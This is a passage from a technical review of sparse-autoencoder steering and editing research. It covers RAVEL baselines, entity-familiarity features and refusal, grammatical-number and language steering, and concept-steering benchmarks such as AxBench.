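An edit with no effect scores about 0.5. At layer 12 of Gemma, the fully random decoder keeps a little over a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline, and the random encoder keeps about two thirds. At the other two sites, the fully trained SAE barely beats the baseline, so the restricted versions had almost no advantage to match. Across all designs, sites and restrictions, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons. The claim that frozen SAEs do as well is therefore too strong for the editing results.

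The soft-frozen result may be explained by how much a feature's direction can still learn while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and a component of 0.6 along a new, perpendicular one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The residual stream of this Gemma model has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is far larger than that and could plausibly produce most of an edit's effect.

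Korznikov and colleagues argue that a direction confined in this way has a negligible chance of closely matching any given feature of the model. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants each SAE feature to correspond to one concept. Editing doesn't require such a close match, because a direction that is only partly right can still push the model the right way. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.90 and then 0.95, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.712 and 0.681, compared with 0.562 for a decoder that could not move. Learning the directions is therefore important for editing, but surprisingly little learning is enough. A good RAVEL score is thus weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

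Other standard measures of SAE quality have the same weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and the SAE quality scores were broadly similar.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It scores SAEs by the effects of ablating their features, and on that measure a trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 and a soft-frozen one by a factor of 1.19. The size of the gap depends on how tightly the baseline is frozen, according to the paper. This suggests that ablation can detect a benefit of training that RAVEL misses, but the benefit over the soft-frozen SAE is modest.

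The IOI experiments had included a similar baseline two years earlier. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on IOI prompts did much better than versions with a frozen random decoder, so their test could distinguish learned directions from random ones. But the frozen versions did about as well as SAEs trained on general web text, the kind people normally use for steering.

Their test limits how many features an edit can change because, if activations are sums of random features, changing enough of them makes any edit trivial. RAVEL's mask has no such limit. With 73,728 features, as in the Gemma experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, training can probably produce a decent edit even from poor features. A high RAVEL score therefore shows that some combination of features, chosen with labelled examples, can change a fact, but it gives little reason to expect that one feature, chosen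 by its label, would do the same. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend reporting the frozen baselines for any new SAE design. Reporting the score of an unedited model and the number of features changed would also help.

### Does the model know this entity?

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features with a much broader effect than changing one word. They first had two Gemma 2 base models, which had no chat training, complete statements about basketball players, movies, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded all other entities.

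They then looked at which SAE features were active on the last token of each entity's name. For each feature they calculated

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

and reversed the sign to look for features that detect unknown entities. To find general features, they calculated the score separately for the four types of entity and ranked each feature by its worst result. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top feature for unknown entities in the smaller model was active on "Wilson Brown" (a player who doesn't exist), "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown entities were also more active than those for known ones on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

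This method selects features by when they are active, without testing what they do. Selecting features this way did not improve steering on AxBench, but here it found a feature with a large effect. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) has since used the same approach in a method for making models forget particular knowledge.

For the steering tests, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat versions of the models and turned the statements into questions. They added the feature's decoder direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They used a steering strength between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases about lacking information.

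On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature to the smaller Gemma model raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, while adding the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

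Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The main text gives only one example of each. Its refusal counts come from questions about unknown entities, so they don't measure how often the model can be made to refuse questions about known ones. The known-entity feature also had a small average effect, which suggests that steering makes the model invent facts much less reliably than it makes the model refuse.

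Despite these limits, the effect held across four types of entity and carried over from a base model to its chat version. Features chosen on short completions also affected a decision about how to answer a user. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a mechanism already in the base model, and they found part of a possible explanation. Some attention heads fetch facts about an entity from its name, and they attend to the name less when the entity is unknown. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities.

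### Would the feature work at its normal strength?

A steering vector with twice the norm of the residual stream could change the model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the feature's usual role. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) replicated the steering result and then tested this possibility directly. They used the smaller Gemma chat model and classified its responses with a newer OpenAI model, which matched human annotations with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. They measured abstention, counting any response that expressed uncertainty, declined or disputed the question's premise instead of answering.

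They compared the published method with editing the same unknown-entity feature only at the entity token. They tested the replication on 400 questions about unknown entities and the single-token edits on another 400.

| Value of the feature | Tokens edited | Change in abstention |
|---|---|---|
| High but natural (about the 95th percentile) | Last token of the name | +1.5 points |
| As high as the published steering makes it | Last token of the name | +12.0 points |
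| Published steering at strength 400 | From that token to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |

The published method raised abstention from 33% to 79%, so the feature can steer the model strongly. At a natural value, the change was 1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the published effect also seems to depend on editing the tokens after the name, including those just before the model's answer. The test can detect effects at natural values, since a separate direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points in a similar experiment.

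Che and Li tested the known-entity feature with pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the feature's activation. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The full vector therefore contained information that helps the model answer, but this feature carried essentially none of it.

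They also ran an interchange test like RAVEL's. On 148 matched pairs of questions, the model abstained 27.7 points more often for unknown entities than for known ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question in each pair into the known one reproduced only 12% of this gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. All four were compatible with no effect. The features detect familiarity quite well, and one of them can force abstention, but there is little evidence that either is the main factor in whether the model abstains.

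Che and Li got better results in one model without the SAE. They averaged the activations for known entities and for unknown entities, and used the difference as a direction. In Llama, copying each prompt's value along this direction reproduced 89% of the natural gap in abstention. Copying values the other way removed only 7% of the gap, presumably because the model holds the same information elsewhere. In Gemma, the first intervention reproduced only 27% of the gap, while the second removed 61%. A direction can therefore be sufficient to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient.

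This redundancy is also a reason to be cautious about the weak SAE results. Che and Li edited one token at one layer, and later parts of the model may have compensated for the change. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction throughout the model and saw a large drop in refusals. The two findings are compatible if the model uses the direction in many places and doesn't depend on any one of them.

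Other follow-ups give little support for using these features to make models more reliable. Che and Li report that a replication by Vicentino (2026) found that steering one feature did not improve a Qwen model's calibration, and that the model invented more facts after several features were ablated. They also cite work by Galeone and colleagues (2026), in which the directions that detected made-up entities could differ from those that controlled refusal. A useful correction would have to make the model decline more often when it lacks the answer, but not when it has it. Strong steering can fail at this, as when the model refused a question about the famous basketball player that it could otherwise have answered.

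*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of the Polish model Bielik, raises two further concerns about relying on familiarity. Steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so someone with access to the activations could turn this protection off. A system that abstains whenever an entity seems unfamiliar would also refuse more questions about obscure people and places, and so would serve some users worse than others.

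## Can features control grammar and the language a model writes in?

Grammar can be tested as exactly as names and facts, but a model has to make grammatical choices in nearly every sentence and keep them consistent. The choice of language affects every word of a response. Researchers have tried steering both, so their results show how well similar interventions work on a single verb, a sentence and a whole answer.

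### Choosing between "is" and "are"

An English verb agrees with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. To continue "The parents near the car" with "were", a model has to carry the number of "parents" past "car". Marks, Rager and colleagues developed a method for tracing processes like this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). It compares two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject and estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the difference in the verb. Testing each feature directly would take a separate run of the model, so the method uses an approximation:

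effect on the verb ≈ slope × (feature's activation in the other sentence − its activation in this one)

The slope is how fast the logit difference between the two verb forms changes as the feature's activation changes. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) adopted this method in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They measured the slope at ten points between the two activations because it can vary between them. The features with the largest effects, and the links between them, make up a circuit.

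These effects are estimates, so researchers still have to change the features and see what happens to the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) ran this test in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, using sentences from Marks and colleagues. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model, and repeated part of the study on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

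They found that they could not rely on "is" and "are" alone, because a feature that favours "is" may have more to do with the progressive ("is walking") than with number. For Pythia, they therefore compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, and lowered the score if an edit changed how likely the model was to produce a verb at all. They then swapped a feature's value between the singular and plural versions of a sentence and calculated

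strength = (score after the swap − original score) / (score of the other sentence − original score)

A strength of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means the verb preference now matches the other sentence. If the two sentences score about equally far from zero, a strength of 0.5 means the model has little or no preference for either verb form. The table gives the results for the most influential noun feature in each model. The first number in each pair is for making a plural subject act as singular, and the second is for the reverse.

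| Position of the verb | Pythia-70m | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a phrase ("The dogs in the park …") | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| After a relative clause ("The dogs that the woman sees …") | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.56, 0.26 | 0.46, 0.69 |
| Inside a relative clause ("The man that the dogs …") | 0.74, 0.19 | 1.10, 0.37 | 0.88, 0.96 |

Setting one feature to values it takes on real text can therefore greatly change the model's choice of verb in three kinds of sentence. This is a much better result than Che and Li got from a similar swap of the unknown-entity feature.

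In Pythia and Gemma, however, the edit works much better in one direction. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this to the models marking nouns as plural and treating singular as the default. They tested every feature in their SAEs for the embeddings of Gemma and Llama (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model) and found only one singular noun feature with a sizeable effect on the verb. There is therefore usually no singular feature to amplify, so someone who wants a singular verb has to remove a plural feature from the noun.

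Pythia also had more features that marked plural nouns than features that changed the verb when altered. One late feature could change the verb but didn't track the number of its subject. In sentences like "The man that the dog sees", setting this feature to a high value on the last word strongly promoted plural verbs. But in normal operation it tracked the number of "dog", while the next verb has to agree with "man", so the model was not using it to choose that verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a feature has to pass two tests: it must change the verb, and its ordinary values must differ clearly between singular and plural subjects.

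Even the features that did affect the verb were less distinct and less general than the table suggests. For verbs after a relative clause, eight of Pythia's embedding features had strengths between 0.20 and 0.64 for making plural subjects act as singular. The strengths add up to 3.6, so the features' effects must overlap a great deal. The features are also strongest on different nouns, one on people and occupations, another on objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words from art and religion. A feature that works well after "children" might do much less after "lamps", and a test set with only a few nouns could miss this.

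Different sentence structures can also rely on different features. Pythia uses one plural verb feature only when other words separate the subject from the verb. It copies this feature onto every word of a relative clause, apparently to keep the information available for the main verb. In "The boys that the mother …", this pushes the model towards a plural verb, although the next verb should agree with "mother". Removing the feature from the last word made the model favour the correct singular verbs more. The same edit would probably harm sentences that rely on the feature, so a correction for one structure could cause errors in another.

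These experiments also suggest caution about circuits found by estimation alone. Solinsky and Pakhomov first ranked possible edits by their slope at a single point. For verbs inside a relative clause, the top 60 included only one of three noun features that later proved to have strong effects. This method also missed important features in Gemma and Llama. Measuring the slope at several points may work better, but it is still an approximation.

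Finally, they looked for features that direct the model's attention from the verb position back to the subject. In one important attention head, 11.0% of the SAE's features more than halved the flow of information about grammatical number when ablated, but so did 11.6% of random directions. The SAEs provided usable features for number, but not for directing attention to the subject.

### One feature for several languages

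The most important plural verb feature in Pythia's output layer promoted English verbs as well as the Portuguese "são" (are), the French "sont" (are) and the Italian "hanno" (have). This suggests that a grammatical feature might work across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

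They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text. For each language, they also trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties such as past tense or feminine gender from the same layer. They then used the circuit method to find the 32 features with the most influence on each classifier. For a given property, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

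Ablating every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's classifiers to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Some drop was inevitable, because Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen the features for their influence on these classifiers, but it is more informative that ablating this quarter alone produced nearly all of the drop. The researchers also noticed that some features with a large effect on the classifier had no similar effect on the generated text.

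They therefore tried to change translations between English, French, German and Turkish. For each grammatical property, they chose one shared feature by hand and clamped it to a multiple of its highest observed activation, keeping the reconstruction error. They edited only the last token at each generation step, to avoid nonsense. They counted an edit as successful if a classifier labelled the steered translation differently from the unsteered one. Across sets of 64 simple test sentences, one feature was often enough to change the number, gender or tense, but for some properties it often failed.

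An earlier version of the paper by Brinkmann and colleagues gives examples from more natural text. In one, the model translated a French sentence about animals that few people regard as dinosaurs into Spanish, and steering with a feature for singular turned it into a sentence about one animal. The model changed the pronoun, the noun and the later verbs so that they agreed with each other, and correctly left "few people" plural.

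A feature for feminine gender had a less precise effect. The English source described a man who met Singapore's prime minister and deputy prime minister. In the steered German translation, "he" became "she", but both named officials became women too. The grammar is consistent and a gender classifier would count the edit as a success, but the translation is wrong about two real people. A past-tense feature turned "is showing" into "showed", but the output also changed a plant's chimney to a reactor.

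Brinkmann and colleagues report that their edits rarely affected other grammatical properties. They measured this as the share of translations in which no other classifier's label changed. As with RAVEL's isolation score, an edit that does nothing scores well on this measure, and the measure would not detect the reactor. On natural text, they had to tune the clamped value for each property and language, and some edits still failed or produced nonsense.

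### Holding a tense for a whole sentence

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, examined these side effects more systematically. They steered tense (past, present or future) and aspect, which describes how an event unfolds over time, as in "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven". They used no SAE. Instead, they calculated directions from labelled sentences with a form of linear discriminant analysis:

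direction = C⁺μ / ‖C⁺μ‖

Here μ is the average activation for sentences with the property, and C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which measures how they vary together. Multiplying by C⁺ gives less weight to directions in which sentences with the same property differ a lot.

Having separate directions for tense and aspect was not enough to steer one without affecting the other. Classifiers could identify tense almost perfectly and aspect nearly as well, and in one layer of Llama the tense and aspect directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.02.

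Klerings and colleagues added a direction at the last token of every generation step and tested the model on three tasks: writing any sentence, repeating a given sentence, and converting a sentence to another tense or aspect, given examples. They counted an edit as effective if a classifier detected the intended property and the text passed checks for repetition and missing verbs.

When the models could write any sentence, steering tense was effective in 94% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for Qwen 2.5 7B, while steering aspect was effective in 66% and 51%. In the other two tasks, where the examples often required a different form from the one being steered towards, steering was effective in 18% to 73% of cases. Each figure comes from the best combination of layer and strength for that task, so a single setting for every task would probably do worse.

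On average, fewer than 50% of edits worked and left the other property unchanged. Failed edits lower this score, unlike the one Brinkmann and colleagues used, so weak steering explains part of the low result. But Klerings and colleagues also found that steering one property often changed both, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

Steering could change the content even more than the grammar. Without steering, Llama responded to three similar requests for a sentence with sentences about a sunset, the sun and background checks at work. Steering towards the present tense made all three begin "I am a 25-year-old". They count as successes because they are fluent and in the present tense. When the model had to repeat "He has thought about this", steering towards the past gave "He had not thought about anything else", which has the intended tense but a quite different meaning.

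The timing of the edit also mattered. Klerings and colleagues asked Llama to repeat "It is snowing" and steered it towards the past tense at different points. Steering just before the verb produced "It was snowing". Steering on the verb's first token had no effect, and steering throughout the output produced a different sentence beginning "It was a". They examined timing in only a few examples, but the pattern makes sense. English expresses tense at one or two places in a sentence, so steering throughout the output also acts on many words unrelated to tense.

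Because these directions came from labelled data and separated the properties well, poor SAE features cannot explain the side effects. Better SAEs may make it easier to find a grammatical feature without labels, but they are unlikely to prevent the side effects on their own.

### Changing the language of a whole response

Output language should suit constant steering better than tense does, since nearly every word shows which language a text is in. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, looked for features specific to German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They ran 1,000 sentences in parallel translations through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each feature as

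score = average activation in the target language − average activation in the other languages

They added the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, using this score as the steering strength. In the first main test, they prompted the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so the steering had to determine the language. They compared this with naming the language in the prompt and with steering individual neurons that respond to one language. The table shows averages over the five languages. BLEU measures how closely a text's word sequences match a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

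| Model | Prompting: right language | Prompting: BLEU | SAE feature: right language | SAE feature: BLEU | Neurons: right language | Neurons: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 30.9 | 96% | 9.1 | 5% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 34.8 | 91% | 11.7 | 25% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 30.7 | 91% | 14.8 | 45% | 11.2 |

A single feature can thus control the language of a whole response almost as reliably as a prompt, and far more reliably than the neurons can. Zwirner and colleagues report the best feature for each language out of three candidates per layer. This selection inflates the SAE results somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such high rates.

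Steering produced BLEU scores less than half of those for prompting. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the loss to extra text after the translation. The steered models usually translated the sentence correctly but then kept writing, sometimes inventing another sentence to translate and sometimes repeating "2.2.2.2". Their examples suggest that translation errors also contributed. One Chinese translation of a sentence about a plane crash leaves out the word for "crashed", and the German example opens with the wrong preposition.

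They then tested whether the features worked on another task, in which Llama read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. For each language, they tried the three features that had done best in translation and reported the best one. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Answers in that language: prompting | Steering | Both | Correct answers in that language: prompting | Steering | Both |
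|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% | 38% | 84% | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 95% | 18% | 44% | 64% |
| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 96% | 13% | 46% | 55% |

The Spanish and Chinese features carried over well, but the German one did not. Steering with it put 97% of Llama's translations into German, compared with only 38% of its answers. A test on translation alone would have made the German and Spanish features look equally dependable.

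Steering beat prompting for Spanish and Chinese, which is unusual in this field, but the prompting baseline was fairly weak. It was a short note after the question, given to a base version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. A chat model would probably have followed the note more often. The gain from combining the two methods is more striking, especially for German, where each method alone worked on little more than a third of the questions but the combination worked on 84%. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that the feature amplifies the instruction in the prompt instead of having to start the change of language by itself.

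Among answers in the right language, steering alone was 4 to 7 percentage points less accurate than prompting. Prompting produced only 20 to 36 such answers per language, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The results show no sign of the large loss of quality seen in the translation test, perhaps because a judge can accept a correct answer followed by unnecessary text, which BLEU penalises.

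Finding these features required the same sentences in six languages, which are hard to find for languages with few translated texts. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, instead use about 100 sentences in the target language and an equal number of random token sequences. They keep the features that are active on every real sentence and discard those that are also active on every random sequence. The discarded features mostly respond to things like punctuation and spacing. In Llama 3.1 8B, typically fewer than five features per language remained at the layer they examined.

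Wong and colleagues tested these features by removing their directions from the model's activations. This made the model much worse at predicting text in the target language and had almost no effect on other languages. Removing the English features, however, changed very little. They suggest that the model's general concepts are so entangled with English that no small set of features represents the language. If so, it may be much easier to steer a model into German than back into English.

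LangFIR steers by adding up the decoder directions of the strongest remaining features, each weighted by its average activation in the target language. The evaluation used the translation task with the unnamed target language, across three models, three datasets and twelve languages. Each score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score, to penalise both the wrong language and poor translations. LangFIR had the best average score of the steering methods. It scored up to 4.7 times as high as the best rival that used text in only one language, and beat the best rival of any kind by up to 2.7 points.

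The smaller margin better indicates how much the SAE adds, because it comes from a comparison that includes methods with access to parallel translations. However, Wong and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, a language-steering benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), on which a simple difference-of-means vector consistently did better than more complex methods.

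## Can a feature make a model write about a chosen concept?

In concept steering, a model has to bring a chosen concept into an answer about something else. A model steered towards baseball and asked for a soup recipe, for example, has to mention baseball and still give the recipe, whereas a model steered into German only has to answer in German. The best-known success of SAE features and their best-known poor result both come from concept steering.

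### From an anger feature to the Golden Gate Bridge

By early 2024, researchers could make GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, write angrily without an SAE. They subtracted its activations on the word "Calm" from those on "Anger" and added the difference while the model continued the phrase "I think you're". In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a report from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda ran the "Anger" activations through an SAE. One feature, which clearly stood for anger, accounted for 16% of the total feature activation on the last piece of the word. Adding that feature's direction alone produced more continuations with words from a list of angry words than adding the full difference did, for the same loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

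The result for weddings was weaker. The original steering vector came from the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". When Conmy and Nanda kept only the SAE features with obvious meanings, the vector became much worse. They improved the original vector by removing two features for blank spaces, which were there only because they had padded the prompts to equal length.

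Later that year, Makelov, Monson and Adebayo, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation*, automated this comparison on small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. They extracted a steering vector for each concept and then looked for single SAE features with similar effects. In a significant number of cases, one feature balanced success and coherence better than the vector did. Anger had a good feature, but only some concepts seem to have one.

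The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration came between these two studies, in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues clamped one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet to 10 times its highest observed activation, and the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, most of the model's replies mentioned the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

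These replies are fluent, and the first two answer the question. They show that one feature can affect long conversations on many subjects in a large commercial model. But the researchers picked this feature out of millions, and the announcement doesn't report how many replies went wrong. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a typical feature would work.

The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that its weak activations included other San Francisco landmarks, while its strongest were nearly all references to the bridge. This matters less for steering than for detection, because steering clamps the feature to a very high value, where the label fits best.

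### Coffee, tennis and pigeons in Llama 3.1

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public tools. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. In place of Anthropic's bridge feature, they used a coffee feature in layer 18. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger in sentences more closely related to coffee. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but at a steering coefficient of 2 it wrote about coffee.

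More abstract features also worked. A feature for regret and sadness turned "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a melancholy story, and one for hypothetical phrases filled an explanation of photosynthesis with "would have". The basic result therefore does not depend on Claude or on Anthropic's SAEs.

Steering in the model's middle layers gave the best balance of effect and control. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers often had little effect. Ronge and colleagues describe this pattern as a qualitative impression.

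The useful strength also varied from feature to feature. The coffee feature needed a coefficient of 2, the one for regret 10 and the one for hypothetical phrases 15. Even for a single feature, a higher strength did not always bring the text closer to the label:

| Feature's label | Start of the prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
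| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea and then coffee at 6, faulty grammar at 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

The switch from baseball to soccer in the first row could be chance. The model picked its words partly at random, so even weak steering can change which word comes next, and the published example shows only one continuation at each strength. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pigeon feature's result, because the answer stayed the same at three strengths.

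Labels were also a poor guide to the context a feature needed to activate. A feature labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". More than 150 features across the model's layers had labels that mentioned coffee. Three of them had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in what activated them and in what steering with them did. Someone who searched for "coffee" and took the first result could easily get a feature that does something else.

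Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are not representative, but they argue that a few easily found failures are still a cause for concern if people want to use the method for safety. That is reasonable, because a single failure can be harmful in that setting. However, the examples don't show how often steering fails. Measuring that would require testing many concepts with a fixed procedure.

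### Five hundred concepts

AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, provided both in January 2025. It covers 500 concepts and steers two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. The concepts come from the automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept has a matching feature. The model responds to 10 instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions serve only to choose the strength. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings, from 0 to 2.

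The comparison included four other methods: prompting, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the difference-of-means vector. For prompting, another language model writes a prompt with instructions for the steered model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a direction from labelled examples and is trained both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. The table gives the overall averages and the scores for the two layers of the larger model.

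| Method | Average | Larger model, layer 20 | Larger model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen consider it a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to treat the gap as a measure of what SAEs have learned, but anyone who only wants text about baseball can use a prompt.

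Like an SAE feature, ReFT-r1 steers with a single direction per concept, but it scored more than three times as high. So these models contain directions that steer much better, just as supervised directions could edit names in GPT-2 Small where SAE features mostly failed. Difference of means also uses labelled examples but did only a little better than the SAE at layer 31. Labels alone are evidently not enough, and it matters that ReFT-r1 trains its direction on the steering task itself.

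### Features that read and features that write

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features because it chose them by labels that describe what activates a feature rather than what the feature makes the model write. They separated input features, which mainly track the text the model has just processed, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes next.

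Both definitions start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most when they apply the logit lens to it. Call this set L. To get the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and take the most activating token from each. If T is the set of those tokens, then

input score = share of the tokens in T that are also in L

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, find the token in L that the model now ranks highest, and calculate

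P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature strongly amplified minus P without steering. On a neutral prompt the second term is close to zero, so one run of the model per feature is enough. The score depends mostly on the probability, because in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens the first factor is still above 0.99 for a token ranked 1,000th.

One input feature in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model was active on the word "primary" and, according to the logit lens, also promoted "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect on the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". The feature seems to signal to later layers that the current word is "primary", so the model predicts what usually follows it. Steering with a feature for "contact", which scored high on both measures,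 similarly made the model write "lenses".

In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of both models, few features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. This seems to conflict with Ronge and colleagues' impression that steering works best in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and different units of strength, and a late feature can have a high output score at a large strength but do little at a small one.

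Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often tokens from L appeared in 20-token continuations of 50 neutral openings. Without a filter, each text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random did not raise it. The gain remained when they considered only later layers, so it is not explained solely by the score selecting late features. The test is partly circular because the output score measures whether steering promotes the tokens in L, and the test counts those same tokens.

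AxBench is a more independent check, because a judge compares the text with the concept's label. Arad and colleagues repeated it on the larger Gemma model and dropped the concepts whose features had low output scores:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

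They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. At layer 31, the filtered score of 0.470 is above the 0.401 that AxBench reports for ReFT-r1. At layer 20, the filtered score is 0.546, which is 87% of ReFT-r1's score and 91% of LoRA's.

### Do the filtered averages cover the same concepts?

The threefold figure compares the filtered scores with the SAE scores that AxBench published. In their own experiment, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement was there before filtering. At layer 31, their unfiltered score was already 0.387, compared with 0.140 in AxBench.

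Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini. They also chose each strength using the number of tokens from L divided by perplexity, instead of the judge's score.

The order of averaging is another likely cause. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test responses and then take the harmonic mean. Their method can never give a lower score than AxBench's, and it can give a respectable score even when every response would score zero under AxBench's method. The scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting come from AxBench, so they don't get this advantage. The claim that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore unreliable.

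The comparison within their own experiment avoids these problems, but the scores it compares cover different sets of concepts. AxBench provides one feature per concept, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average without changing the scores of the remaining concepts. The filtered score covers only the concepts that passed, while the baselines cover all 500.

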